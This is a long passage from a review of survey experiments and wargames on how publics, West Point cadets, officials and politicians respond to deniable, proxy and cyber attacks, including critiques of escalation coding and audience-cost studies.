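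The four-point question about guilt may have been too crude. In the first experiment, one person who chose "probably responsible" might have been 60% sure and another 90% sure. If denial made people less sure without changing their answer, the analysis would have missed that doubt and attributed its effect to something else. Overwhelming evidence would leave less of this unmeasured doubt. The apparent rise of 2.9 points might then be a small sign that people who are certain of the culprit resent the lie, as the objection about insulting people's intelligence predicts.

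### What the mediation analysis cannot prove

These shares depend on an assumption called sequential ignorability, which Pischedda and colleagues also had to make in their study of anger. It requires, among other things, that no unmeasured factor influences both the belief and the response. The researchers did not assign the beliefs at random, so such a factor could exist. For example, people who dislike war may be slower to accept that Iran was guilty and also less willing to bomb it. Bloch and McManus adjusted for general attitudes to military force, nationalism and trust, which reduces this problem, but they could not measure everything that affects both answers.

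The order of the questions is another problem. Respondents said what the United States should do before they said how certain, worried or insulted they were. Someone who had just opposed an airstrike might have expressed doubt about Iran's guilt to justify that choice. The calculation would still attribute the lower support to doubt, even though the doubt resulted from the opposition.

The printed questionnaire also appears to swap the reminders given with the questions about guilt, reputation and insult. It reminds people who had read the denial that Iran had *claimed* responsibility, and people who had read the claim that Iran had denied it. If respondents had really seen these reminders, their answers would be hard to interpret. This is probably only a labelling error, because over 93% of respondents correctly recalled what Iran had said, and those who had read the denial were much less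 certain of Iran's guilt.

None of these problems affects the main finding that support was 13.7 points lower after a denial than after a confession. To establish why, researchers would need an experiment that also changes the beliefs directly, for example by telling randomly chosen participants that allies would respect an American decision not to respond.

### Who responds to a denial

Denials lowered support for escalation almost equally among hawks and doves. In the first experiment, a denial lowered the escalation score by an estimated 12.7 points among people who were more hawkish than 90% of the sample and by 14.7 points among those who were more dovish than 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bloch and McManus also tested whether the effect depended on nationalism or on trust in other countries, the news media or the government, and found no consistent pattern.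 They take this as a sign that the results may apply in other democracies, where people's attitudes differ from those of Americans.

Distrust may matter when the evidence comes from the government. In the experiment with satellite images, a denial lowered the score by an estimated 9 points among people who trusted government information least and raised it by an estimated 3 among those who trusted it most. Trust in the government made no such difference in the other two experiments, where the evidence came from independent observers. That contrast makes sense, but the researchers had not registered the test in advance, and trust did not significantly change the denial's effect on people's certainty about Iran's guilt.

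Bloch and McManus warn that political polarisation and fake evidence made with artificial intelligence could make people more willing to doubt real evidence in future. Their data support this only weakly, since trust in the news media did not reliably affect how people responded to a denial.

Government officials may respond differently from the public. They see more intelligence, so they have less reason for doubt, although Bloch and McManus expect them to care at least as much about reputation and insult. If officials are already certain who attacked, the closest guide to how they might react is the experiment with overwhelming evidence, in which denial made little difference. Doubt may matter more to allied countries, which may welcome an excuse not to get involved. Their reputation is usually not at stake, and they have not suffered the insult.

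### The explosion at a NATO base

Pischedda and Cheon (2023), in *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, found no such benefit from a denial. In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they surveyed 854 US residents about a fictional explosion at a NATO base in Poland that supplied weapons to Ukraine. President Putin had earlier warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the supplies continued. In the scenario, intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was probably responsible but had not ruled out an accident. Russia claimed responsibility in one version and denied it in the other.

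Respondents' support for an airstrike on a Russian base in Ukraine was not significantly lower after a denial than after a claim of responsibility, and neither was their support for a war against Russian forces there. The table compares the four experiments.

| Experiment | People | Accused | Target | Evidence | Support for airstrikes and war after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloch and McManus | 954 | Iran | US oil tankers | Observers said the ships looked Iranian | Much lower |
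| Bloch and McManus | 477 | Qatar | US oil tankers | Observers said the ships looked Qatari | Much lower |
| Bloch and McManus | 492 | Iran | US oil tankers | Witnesses, satellite images, intelligence and journalism | No significant difference |
| Pischedda and Cheon | 854 | Russia | NATO base in Poland | Russia probably responsible, accident possible | No significant difference |

Pischedda and Cheon's study was large enough to detect an effect the size of the one in the first tanker experiment, but they did not find one. If about 427 people read each version, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations, and the first tanker experiment found a difference of 0.58. But if the true effect was only 0.14 standard deviations, as in the tanker experiment with overwhelming evidence, a study of 854 people had only about an even chance of detecting it. Their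 result is therefore compatible with a small calming effect.

The strength of the evidence does not explain the conflicting findings either. Pischedda and Cheon left open the possibility of an accident, which should have made Russia's denial easier to believe. But Putin's warning gave Russia an obvious motive, and in May 2022 many Americans may have been ready to blame Russia whatever the analysts concluded. The effect was larger for Qatar than for Iran, which suggests that denials work less well for countries people distrust.

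Russia is also far more powerful than Iran or Qatar. Bloch and McManus expect a denial to matter less when the attacker is strong, because many people will oppose military action whatever the attacker says, leaving less support for a denial to reduce. There was probably still some support for a denial to reduce in Russia's case, since about a third of the Americans in Kreps and Das's experiment supported airstrikes against Russia after a cyberattack.

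Fear may have cancelled out part of the effect as well. A nuclear power that openly admits to bombing a NATO base seems ready for a wider war, so its confession might make some Americans angrier and others more cautious. Pischedda and Cheon found some indirect support for this, because people were more willing to meet Putin's demand to stop sending weapons when Russia had claimed responsibility. Iran's confession would be less frightening, so anger could have had more influence in the tanker experiments.

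The targets also differed. Iran and Qatar had attacked American ships, whereas Russia had attacked a base in Poland, an ally the United States is committed to defending. America's reputation was still at stake, but Americans may have felt less insulted. A tanker experiment that named Russia would show how much the attacker's identity matters. Until someone runs one, it is unclear whether the Persian Gulf results apply to attacks by Russia or China.

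Pischedda and Cheon conclude that a denial can make an attack less useful as a threat without making it safer for the attacker. An attacker that will not admit what it has done may seem unwilling to risk an open fight, which encourages the victim to resist. It may also seem dishonest, which gives the victim little reason to trust a promise to stop attacking in return for concessions. These drawbacks matter less to a state that only wants to destroy something.

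### Attacks by proxies

A state that uses a proxy can admit that an attack happened, and even who carried it out, while denying that it ordered the attack. Sukin and Hedgecock explain that a sponsor never controls its proxy completely. Even when everyone knows that Iran funds an armed group, outsiders may not know whether Iran planned a particular attack, so Iran can claim that the group acted alone or disobeyed instructions.

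Using a proxy seems to protect the sponsor of an attack only a little. Williamson (2024), in *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?*, used experiments in three surveys to study how Americans respond to hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. People blamed the foreign government modestly less when it had used a proxy, and they were less inclined to demand sanctions on its senior leaders. But their attitudes towards more forceful American responses did not change.

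One possible reason is that sanctions on named leaders punish them personally, so people want to know that those leaders ordered the attack. Force can also be used to stop the next attack, so someone who is unsure whether Moscow gave the order may still want to destroy the group that carried it out.

The target people have in mind therefore matters. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40% of Americans would support an airstrike whether the attackers were Russian soldiers or a militia that Russia pays. Using the militia would spare Russia the worst of the retaliation only if those people wanted to bomb the militia rather than Russian bases. Williamson says his result concerns forceful responses by the US government, whereas Sukin and Hedgecock summarise it as showing that people want force against proxies no less than against the states that sponsor them. On their reading, a sponsor could still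 avoid an attack on its own territory.

Sukin and Hedgecock note that retaliating against a proxy does little harm to the state that sponsors it, which can keep paying for attacks. A victim that wants to deter further attacks may therefore feel it has to strike the sponsor directly. They cite research by Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues, who found that crises involving proxies were more likely to escalate, even when the proxy's first incursion was nonviolent. That research does not prove that proxies cause escalation, because states may turn to them in disputes that were already dangerous. The cadets in Sukin and Hedgecock's own study were also more likely to choose escalation after deniable attacks, though they preferred milder responses overall.

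Williamson's findings resemble those from the tanker experiment with overwhelming evidence. In both studies, people had good reason to connect the attack to a foreign state, and deniability made them somewhat less willing to punish that state by peaceful means but had little effect on their support for military action. In the tanker experiment, a denial reduced support for condemnation and sanctions but had no significant effect on support for airstrikes or war. A denial substantially reduced support for force only in the first two tanker experiments, where the evidence was weaker.

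## Cadets, officers and wargame players

The people who choose targets or brief the president may react to an attack differently from the public. Melle Scholten and Kirill Zhirkov ran identical conjoint experiments on American citizens and State Department employees. According to the abstract in National Affairs' *martial arts*, the employees were more opposed to military action against other democracies. Soldiers may differ from the public in the opposite direction. Sukin and Hedgecock cite work by Tyler Jost and colleagues, who found that military cadets, like officers in general, are more hawkish than civilians.

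Researchers have rarely asked trained people and the public about the same cyberattack, so most comparisons between the two groups are indirect. The main evidence on trained people comes from a survey experiment with cadets and from wargames, in which players work through a fictional crisis, often in teams and for several hours.

### What the cadets chose

In Sukin and Hedgecock's study, 735 West Point cadets read about a cyberattack or an equally deadly armed attack in Somalia, carried out by Iran's army, Iranian-sponsored insurgents, or insurgents with no named sponsor. Nearly nine in ten were in their third or fourth year, and almost all of those will become Army officers. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that the response to an attack this small would probably start with officers in the field, who could choose a limited reply or pass larger options up the chain of command. The cadets' views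 on striking a local armed group are therefore more relevant than their views on striking Iran, which would be a decision for the president.

A third of the cadets who read about a cyberattack wanted to respond with a kinetic operation, so the firebreak did not hold for them. But the cadets still showed a cyber discount. At least 48% chose a kinetic operation after an armed attack by the sponsored insurgents, at least 15 points more than after cyberattacks in general. Kreps and Schneider found a similar gap of 13 points among the public, but the comparison is rough because they asked about airstrikes after an attack that had killed thousands.

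Cadets were more likely to choose a kinetic strike on Iran after an attack by Iran's army (27%) than after one by insurgents Iran sponsored (7%). With about 245 cadets per attacker, the 95% confidence interval for this 20-point difference is roughly 14 to 26 points. The type of attack had a smaller effect than the attacker's identity. Support for a kinetic strike on a state was about 8 points lower after a cyberattack than after an armed attack, adjusting for the cadets' backgrounds and opinions.

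The cadets were no less willing to use force overall when an attack was deniable. Support for a military response, whether cyber or kinetic, was about 6 points higher after a cyberattack than after an armed attack, though not significantly so. It was 10 points higher after an attack by unsponsored insurgents than after one by Iran's army. Cadets mostly shifted the target from Iran to the insurgents, and Williamson's respondents may likewise have been thinking of force against the proxies when they supported it after proxy attacks.

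### Why cyberattacks seemed to provoke more escalation

In Sukin and Hedgecock's main result, 40.7% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and only 5.0% after an armed attack. Their coding accounts for part of this gap, because no reply to an armed attack by Iran's army could count as escalation. After a cyberattack by insurgents, a kinetic operation against either the insurgents or the state counted as escalation, as did a cyber operation against the state.

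Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge that this would make even cadets who chose at random seem to escalate more after cyberattacks, so they compared the cadets' choices with random ones. For a cyberattack by the sponsored insurgents, they calculate that random choice would produce 43% de-escalation, 14% proportional replies and 43% escalation. These percentages are 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7, which implies seven possible replies, but the published list has eight because it separates sanctions on the state from sanctions on the insurgents. With eight replies, the figures would be 50%, 12.5% and 37.5%.

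Of the cadets' choices, 16% were de-escalation, 30% proportional and 54% escalation. Cadets chose the mildest replies less often than random choice would produce, the proportional reply more often, and escalation 11 points more often. With about 120 cadets in this version, an overall difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The same method applies to the whole experiment. If all cadets had the same seven options, random choice would produce escalation in 2/7 of replies to a cyberattack by Iran's army and 3/7 of replies to one by either group of insurgents, an average of 38%. For armed attacks the figures are zero, 2/7 and 2/7, an average of 19%. The coding alone would produce a gap of 19 points, about half of the observed gap of 36. The cadets escalated in 40.7% of replies to cyberattacks, close to the 38% expected from random choice. The more unusual result is that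 they escalated in 5.0% of replies to armed attacks, far below the expected 19%.

The comparison between attackers is weaker still. Cadets escalated after 13.5% of attacks by Iran's army and 27.5% of attacks by insurgents, a gap of 14 points. If they had chosen their responses at random, they would have escalated after about 14% and 36%, a gap of 21 points. The difference is therefore no evidence that cadets are more eager to escalate when the attack comes from a proxy.

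Beating random choice is also a weak test, because the realistic alternative is that cadets had firm preferences that the type of attack did not change. The table applies Sukin and Hedgecock's coding to 100 imaginary cadets who each give the same answer to every attack by the sponsored insurgents. Forty-seven want a kinetic operation against the insurgents, 29 want a cyber operation against them, 16 want a nonmilitary reply and 8 want to strike Iran by kinetic or cyber means.

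| Attack by sponsored insurgents | Whose choices | De-escalation | Proportional | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Random | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Cyber | Real cadets | 16% | 30% | 54% |
| Cyber | Imaginary cadets | 16% | 29% | 55% |
| Armed | Random | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Armed | Real cadets | 43% | 48% | 9% |
| Armed | Imaginary cadets | 45% | 47% | 8% |

The imaginary cadets want the same response after either kind of attack, yet their coded percentages almost exactly match those of the real cadets. The 47 who always want a kinetic operation against the insurgents count as escalating after a cyberattack and as responding proportionally after an armed attack. The coded percentages are therefore not evidence that a cyberattack made anyone want a stronger response.

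Other results show that the real cadets did change their answers. Across all attackers, only 12% chose a cyber operation after an armed attack, and the share was about 32 points higher after a cyberattack. This shift towards replying in kind works against escalation. Sukin and Hedgecock got similar results when they counted only one threshold at a time, but an armed attack is still at the top of the scale when that threshold is the one between cyber and kinetic means.

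The researchers defend the coding on the ground that real escalation also has an upper limit. This is reasonable for estimating how often a conflict will cross a new threshold. A government considering hacking a rival would need to know that a third of cadets would respond with physical force, even if the same cadets would have wanted physical force after any attack. But the result does not show that the government could have avoided that force by attacking openly.

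### Whose ladder is it?

The coding also assumes that cadets rank the replies in the same order as the researchers do. It counts any kinetic reply to a cyberattack as escalation, but a cadet who thinks a soldier's death is equally bad whatever weapon caused it might regard an airstrike on the hackers as an equal response.

Experts surveyed by Lin-Greenberg placed more visible actions higher on the escalation ladder, which gives some reason to rank cyber below kinetic action. Casualties also matter, so it could be hard to rank a deadly cyberattack against a show of force that kills no one.

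Lin-Greenberg argues that widely used datasets of military disputes need more precise coding because newer ways of using force are not well separated in them. Experiments could also be made more precise by asking each respondent to rank the original attack and the possible replies by seriousness. Researchers could then count a reply as escalation if the respondent ranked it above the attack, which would also fit the RAND definition of escalation.

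If officials see cyberattacks as less intense, that could explain both a milder response to them and a preference for using them. An attacker still could not infer how much damage it could do before officials stopped seeing cyberattacks as less intense. Lin-Greenberg's ranking covers actions in general, and the severity that respondents assign to an action is not the same as the response they would recommend.

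### Doubt, deniability and fear of a wider war

The cadets' responses are mostly consistent with Hedgecock and Sukin's earlier finding that uncertainty lowers support for retaliation. Fewer cadets wanted to bomb the state when its responsibility was deniable. Escalation rates still rose because researchers measured each reply against a less intense attack.

The vignette also named the attackers, so cadets could strike the insurgents without knowing whether Iran had given the order. In a survey about an unidentified hacker, respondents may have no such target. Even among cadets who suspected a state was behind the unsponsored group, 72% preferred to retaliate against the group and 8% against the suspected sponsor.

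Doubt about Iran's role does not seem to have been the main reason cadets spared it. Among those who read about the sponsored group, 71% thought its ties to Iran were strong. In their written explanations, cadets more often worried about starting a larger war. One wrote that "physically attacking Iran would cause way too much conflict in the long run". According to Sukin and Hedgecock, relatively few wrote that the United States could not prove Iran's role or would look like the aggressor.

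The cadets' vocabulary also suggests that many were trying to match their response to the attack. Words beginning with "proport-", as in "proportional", appeared 89 times in their explanations, compared with 49 for "escal-" and 18 for "deter". As in the experiments on the public, the cadets may have thought of these reasons after choosing.

More vengeful cadets and those with a worse opinion of Iran were more likely to escalate, while political party made no clear difference. Slight evidence suggests that training encourages caution. Second-year cadets were 13.5 percentage points more likely than third-year cadets to choose a kinetic strike on a state, but only 11% of the sample were in their second year, and fourth-year cadets did not differ from third-year ones.

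### Cyberattacks that officials left unanswered

More senior players have shown much greater restraint. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* reviewed six strategic games that the Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016. Each involved 150 to 200 American government experts and senior leaders, who could use diplomatic, economic or military means to resolve a crisis. The adversary and the intensity of the crisis varied between games.

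In all six games, the adversary launched large cyberattacks, some with effects in allied countries comparable to those of nuclear weapons. None of the teams playing the American side responded to them. One player explained, "this is cyber—it's different psychologically." The organisers had told players who was responsible, so doubt about who had attacked cannot explain their restraint.

Players were also reluctant to use cyber weapons themselves. In five of the games, they launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put forces on nuclear alert than to launch a cyberattack, and some feared that hacking could lead to nuclear war. The exception was a game in which the American team's leader took unusual risks, attacking civilian and military networks early, before a large conventional offensive.

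These games are stronger evidence that officials can tolerate severe cyberattacks than that they usually will. If each game counts as one observation, no retaliation in six games is still compatible with a true retaliation rate as high as 39%. The games also had no version in which bombs did the same damage, for comparison. Players who are already fighting a conventional war against the country that launched a cyberattack may see no point in answering it separately.

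Schneider suggests that the United States may be able to absorb cyberattacks because it has so much conventional and nuclear power in reserve. Alternatively, a virtual attack may not provoke the gut reaction that physical danger does, although anger explained little of the cyber discount in the railway experiment by Shandler and colleagues.

Players from private industry also showed little demand for military retaliation in a wargame. War on the Rocks' *Cyber Attacks on Critical Infrastructure* reports that they made almost 50 requests for government help over two days. Seven were for help from the Defense Department, four seeking information and three seeking retaliation after a major cyberattack on the electric and nuclear sectors. The companies may have been concerned mainly with restoring their systems, and they could reasonably have considered retaliation the government's responsibility.

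Other policymakers have been readier to act. The think tank CSIS ran games about deadly cyberattacks with American policymakers. In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri conclude that policymakers lack a coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. In the game involving Russia, one private security company was highly confident that the Russian government was responsible, another blamed independent hackers, and the National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion.

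According to the account republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), some players were willing to accuse Russia and begin retaliating without certainty because the attack was so severe. One said, "We should be willing to jump the gun." Others wanted to wait for definite attribution. Officials, like members of the public, therefore disagree about how much proof they need. This disagreement is compatible with Jardine, Porter and Shandler's finding that the public as a whole starts to support retaliation well short of certainty.

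### The 580-player nuclear crisis

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) varied cyber capabilities at random in a much larger game, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They recruited 580 players, including officials, military officers, academics, businesspeople and students. The players, about 71% of them American, formed 115 teams at a dozen events in several countries and online. They were better informed than a typical survey sample but not equivalent to a national security cabinet, since only 15% described themselves as cyber experts and 16% as nuclear experts.

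Each team ran an invented nuclear-armed country whose equally powerful neighbour had taken over a disputed region. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Some teams had a cyber weapon, called an exploit, that could disable the neighbour's nuclear command system. Some learned that the neighbour had an exploit that could disable theirs. For the other teams, either both conditions applied or neither did.

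The game tests the fear that discovering a cyber threat to their command systems would push leaders to launch nuclear weapons while they still could. It does not directly test retaliation, because the vulnerable teams had not yet suffered a cyberattack on those systems. No team launched nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% of teams did, and all of them had an exploit.

| Team's situation | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
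|---|---|
| Had an exploit and no vulnerability | 21% |
| Had both | 11% |
| Had a vulnerability and no exploit | 0% |
| Had neither | 0% |

If the teams were evenly divided, about nine teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons, and none without one did. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 21% and 11% amounts to roughly three teams and easily could be. Schneider and colleagues attribute the pattern to overconfidence. Teams thought they could disable the enemy's nuclear forces, and many therefore also planned to attack those forces by other means.

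Vulnerability more often made players cautious. Among players whose teams had a vulnerability and no exploit, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability encouraged nuclear restraint. Several doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work. But some teams automated nuclear launches or authorized lower-level commanders to order them. One team told those commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on its command system. So the restraint in the Naval War College games does not extend to every target.

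Players were much more willing to use cyber weapons than players in the earlier games. Even in the first scenario, 40% of teams attacked military networks and 30% attacked civilian ones. In the second, more than 80% of teams with the exploit used it, and about 30% of teams without it included it in their plans anyway. Many players considered the exploit less escalatory, partly because they thought the enemy might not be able to trace it.

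Players were more willing to use cyber weapons in this game, where the two countries were equally powerful, which may support Schneider's suggestion that American superiority explains the restraint in the earlier games. But when researchers asked respondents how an imbalance of power would have changed their plans, at least 40% thought it would have increased their use of cyber operations, whether the adversary was stronger or weaker. The two sets of games also differed in their players and period.

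Many wargame players thought hacking was a safe option, but a third of the West Point cadets wanted to answer a cyberattack with physical force. A country may therefore underestimate the response to its own cyberattack. These were different people judging different attacks, so the comparison does not show how large the mismatch would be. An attack on nuclear command systems would threaten the victim's ability to defend itself, but the attack in Somalia did not.

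Players in another game seemed resigned to being hacked. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) analysed 394 games with 1,090 players. Players chose an action, heard any threats from their opponents, and could then change their minds. This let the researchers see when a threat had prevented an attack, which historical records rarely show. Players made threats far less often in response to a possible cyber operation than to a possible kinetic attack, even though threats were about equally effective at stopping both.

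This cyber discount differs from the one in the surveys. Players did less to prevent cyber operations, perhaps because they expected them to happen anyway. This does not show that they would have retaliated less after a destructive one.

### Whether cyber options reduce escalation

Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano compared the public's response to an international crisis with that of people with more relevant training. For the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?*, they surveyed about 3,000 adults in the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised one of two fictional nuclear-armed countries in a territorial dispute. The researchers varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could recommend cyber operations in response.

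| Preferred strategy | United States | Russia | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalate | 39.0% | 51.0% | 47.1% |
| Respond proportionally | 51.2% | 33.2% | 47.4% |
| Escalate | 9.9% | 15.8% | 5.5% |

Among Americans, support for escalation stayed between 8% and 11% in all four versions, so a cyber incident did not noticeably change it. The presence of nuclear weapons may have kept support low, and respondents were also encountering the crisis for the first time.

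The countries rank differently here than in the railway experiment by Shandler and colleagues, where Israelis supported retaliation more than Americans did. One possible reason is that Israelis in the railway experiment were shown a terrorist attack on their own country, while those in the crisis simulation advised an invented one. National differences in one scenario may therefore be a poor guide to differences in another.

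An earlier version of the crisis game had 400 participants, of whom just over half were students and a quarter were in the military. Twenty of them (5%) wanted to escalate, about half the rate among the American public. The samples are large enough that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the game's participants met in person, studied detailed briefing packets and came from several countries, so their training may not explain the difference.

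The game also shows that cyber options can change how participants respond without changing the share who want to escalate. When the rival had not used cyber operations, 57 of 100 participants with cyber options wanted to de-escalate, compared with 28 of 100 without them. Most of the difference came from people who would otherwise have chosen a proportional reply. When the rival had used cyber operations, the figures were 41 and 44, so having cyber options made no clear difference to participants' initial preference.

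Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024) report in *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* that cyber options reduce escalation because players use them in place of more conventional actions. The Atlantic Council survey found a similar pattern. Among Americans, 110 without cyber options chose a show of military force, compared with 66 in a group of about the same size that had them.

Part of this may come from the longer list of options, just as part of the cadets' escalation came from the coding. If researchers add cyber options, some people will choose them, leaving fewer to choose the original ones. Adding several kinds of diplomatic protest might also have reduced support for a show of force. A better test would add the same number of options for both groups, with cyber operations for one and nonmilitary measures of similar severity for the other.

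Even so, cyber operations give leaders a way to respond without bombing, and people seem willing to accept them as a substitute. Whether that calms a real crisis also depends on how the other side responds to being hacked, which a one-round game cannot test.

### What games add and what they lose

Vignette respondents usually give an immediate opinion on their own, while a wargame team can have several hours to discuss the evidence, consider the adversary's response and combine different measures. In Schneider and colleagues' game, which took about three hours, a player who wanted to use nuclear weapons reported that the rest of the team had "overruled and impeached" him or her as head of the executive. A survey would have recorded that player's preference but not the team's rejection of it.

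Players may also understand the situation better than survey respondents do. Schneider and colleagues gave the same scenario to players of an online version of their game and to people taking a survey. Among the players, 97.5% answered the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 73% of the survey respondents. This could matter a great deal in cyber experiments, where someone who misses a sentence about who attacked may simply assume who it was.

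Players on the same wargame team influence one another through discussion, which reduces the effective sample size. The 580 players produced 115 team decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting Kreps and Schneider's gap between 42% and 55% support for airstrikes, a game comparing a cyber attack with a conventional one would need about 230 teams in each version, or roughly 2,300 players in teams of five. A survey could test the same gap with about 460 people.

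Vignettes are therefore better for separating the effect of the weapon from the effects of deaths, doubt and the attacker's identity, while games are better for finding responses researchers did not think to list, such as letting junior commanders launch nuclear weapons after a cyberattack. Free-play games like those at the Naval War College allow the most invention, but each one develops differently, so it is hard to tell what caused the outcome.

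More realistic exercises are also not always more interactive. In Schneider and colleagues' game, teams made one plan for each scenario and faced no live opponent, so that every team could respond to the same situation. Many teams wrote conditional plans for what they would do if the other country attacked again, but they never found out whether their predictions were right.

Researchers could combine surveys and wargames by giving officers and members of the public the same short account of an attack, recording their individual answers, and then having randomly chosen groups discuss it before answering again. If officers were more restrained in their first answers, training or selection would be a likely reason. If both officers and the public became more restrained after discussion, the difference between survey and wargame results would be due more to the format than to the participants.

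## From survey answers to what governments do

Public demand for retaliation matters to an attacker only if it changes what the victim's government does. Polls taken after real attacks cannot easily show whether it does, because leaders and voters react to the same events. If 70% of the public wants an airstrike and the president orders one, the president may have followed the polls or may have wanted the airstrike anyway. Some researchers have therefore run experiments on politicians, changing only what the politicians hear about public opinion.

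### Whether elected leaders follow opinion

Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, tested current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, using a scenario printed in the paper's supplementary information. In the scenario, ten armed terrorists emerge from a tunnel near the Lebanese border, planning to take hostages in a Jewish town. Israeli soldiers catch some of them, but others escape into Lebanon, and several soldiers are wounded. The government is considering whether to send special forces and planes to attack the terrorists' bases. Security officials disagree about whether this would deter future attacks or start a larger conflict.

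Some of the politicians read that the public strongly supported the operation, and the others read that the public strongly opposed it. In both versions, polls showed that more than 75% of voters held that view, and citizens were demonstrating and writing to their representatives. The politicians were more willing to use force when they read that the public supported it.

The researchers found contact details for 288 current and former members, and 87 answered. If about 43 people read each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference in support is about ±21 percentage points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that opinion influenced the politicians than of how large that influence was. Left-wing parties were overrepresented (40% of the sample, compared with 26% of everyone eligible), and religious parties were underrepresented.

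About three-quarters of the respondents had left the Knesset and no longer had a seat to lose, so public opinion might have a larger effect on sitting members. But 43% had been ministers or deputy ministers, so many knew how such decisions are made.

The politicians also rated the likely consequences of defying the public, such as losing seats or the fall of the government. They rated these for a government that went to war against the public's wishes and for one that stayed out of a war the public wanted. The second case is closer to that of a leader who wants to ignore a cyberattack. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo report that the politicians expected going against public opinion to cause serious political damage.

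Voters can also influence policy by choosing leaders who already agree with them. In further experiments, Israelis and Americans judged hypothetical parties or candidates with randomly varied policies and personal characteristics. Security policy influenced their choices as much as economic or religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. A president may therefore share the public's view of an attack without consulting polls. However, the Israeli version described security policy only on a scale from dovish to hawkish, so it does not show whether voters would punish a leader for leaving a particular cyberattack unanswered.

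Researchers have found such effects outside Israel too. Allison and colleagues cite an experiment by Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia in the British Parliament, in which information about public opinion changed politicians' views on international issues. They also cite Lin-Greenberg's finding that public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force.

Public opinion was unusually clear in the Knesset experiment. But the SolarWinds poll found equal support for sanctions and for a cyber or physical operation, so a president could have chosen either and claimed public support.

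### Leaders who do not face competitive elections

Authoritarian leaders can also suffer politically for disappointing their citizens. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the domestic political damage leaders suffer when they make a threat and fail to carry it out. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe looked for audience costs in China in 2019, using two survey experiments about the country's territorial and maritime disputes. Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force.

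But the respondents approved of vague, tough statements even when no action followed. They also approved more of restraint when the government justified it by promising future success. A Chinese government that did not want to retaliate after an attack might therefore satisfy much of the public with words. The experiments measured approval of the government, not its decisions, and researchers are unlikely to be able to repeat the Knesset experiment on China's leaders. The Chinese government can also influence how much the public learns about an attack.

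*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people in one country expect leaders in another to face audience costs, which are domestic penalties for backing down. The 1,404 American respondents did expect these penalties, and expected them to be about as large in a dictatorship as in a democracy. The result is evidence about how Americans interpret a dictator's threats, but it does not show that dictators and elected leaders actually face the same penalties.

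Authoritarian governments try to protect their image after a cyberattack. Abramson and Baram (2024), in *Saving face in the cyberspace*, analysed what Gulf states said in Arabic after intrusions became public. The governments played down the damage, praised themselves or accused others. When hackers had leaked or faked information, the governments also had to deal with the information itself. Abramson and Baram see this rhetoric as a way to contain cyber conflict.

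If embarrassment pushed these governments towards retaliation, such statements might have relieved the pressure. But analysing the statements cannot show what the governments would have done without them. A government that did not intend to retaliate might say the same things, and it might be speaking to investors or foreign allies as much as to its citizens.

### Replies that satisfy the public

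Even a leader who has to respond may not have to use much force. In *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs*, Shandler (2026) asked respondents to evaluate a president's leadership after the use of cyber or conventional force. They considered even brief, inconsequential cyberattacks forceful enough to fulfil the president's threat. Shandler concludes that a leader can use a minor cyberattack to get out of their own threat without incurring the usual audience costs.

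Suppose, as an invented example, that a president threatens force after an attack. If she then orders airstrikes, 60% of the public approves of her leadership, compared with 35% if she does nothing, so the audience cost of backing down is 25 percentage points. If a token cyberattack would bring approval to 55%, she could avoid 20 of those 25 points without airstrikes.

This could explain how a government can avoid war even when its public wants retaliation. If most people who ask for force mainly want to see their leader do something, survey support for airstrikes overstates the pressure to order them. But the president's opponents might ridicule a token cyberattack, and her approval might then fall. A president who had promised airstrikes would also find it harder to present a cyberattack as keeping her word.

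A cyber reply can satisfy voters only if they hear about it, but announcing it may put the enemy's leaders under pressure to respond in turn. Fischerkeller (2021), in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, argues that a cyber operation whose effects can be reversed looks like a weak commitment and may encourage the other side to escalate. He also warns that the other side is less likely to believe that damage beyond the target was an accident if it happens during a crisis.

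In *A fragile public preference for cyber strikes* (Shandler, Gross and Canetti, 2021), people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel generally preferred cyber strikes to conventional ones, but those who had watched a news report of a deadly cyberattack did not. Shandler, Gross and Canetti attribute this difference to viewers no longer seeing cyber weapons as less lethal.

This result is probably not independent of the railway experiment described earlier. Both studies used television news reports in the same three countries, and Shandler, Gross and Canetti's total of 2,585 respondents equals the 1,848 in the main railway experiment plus the 737 in its follow-up. The result still helps to interpret that experiment's average ratings, which combined support for cyber and missile strikes. A deadly cyberattack seems to have had more effect on which kind of strike people wanted than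 on the average rating.

Allison and colleagues found a similar pattern in their conjoint experiment. Respondents rated each possible strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval). With deaths and the chance of success held constant, approval was only 0.061 points higher for cyber strikes than for conventional ones, with a 95% confidence interval from about -0.01 to 0.13. Increasing the chance of success from 65% to 95% raised approval by 0.179 points, about three times as much. The preference for cyber strikes was clearer when respondents had to choose between two strikes.

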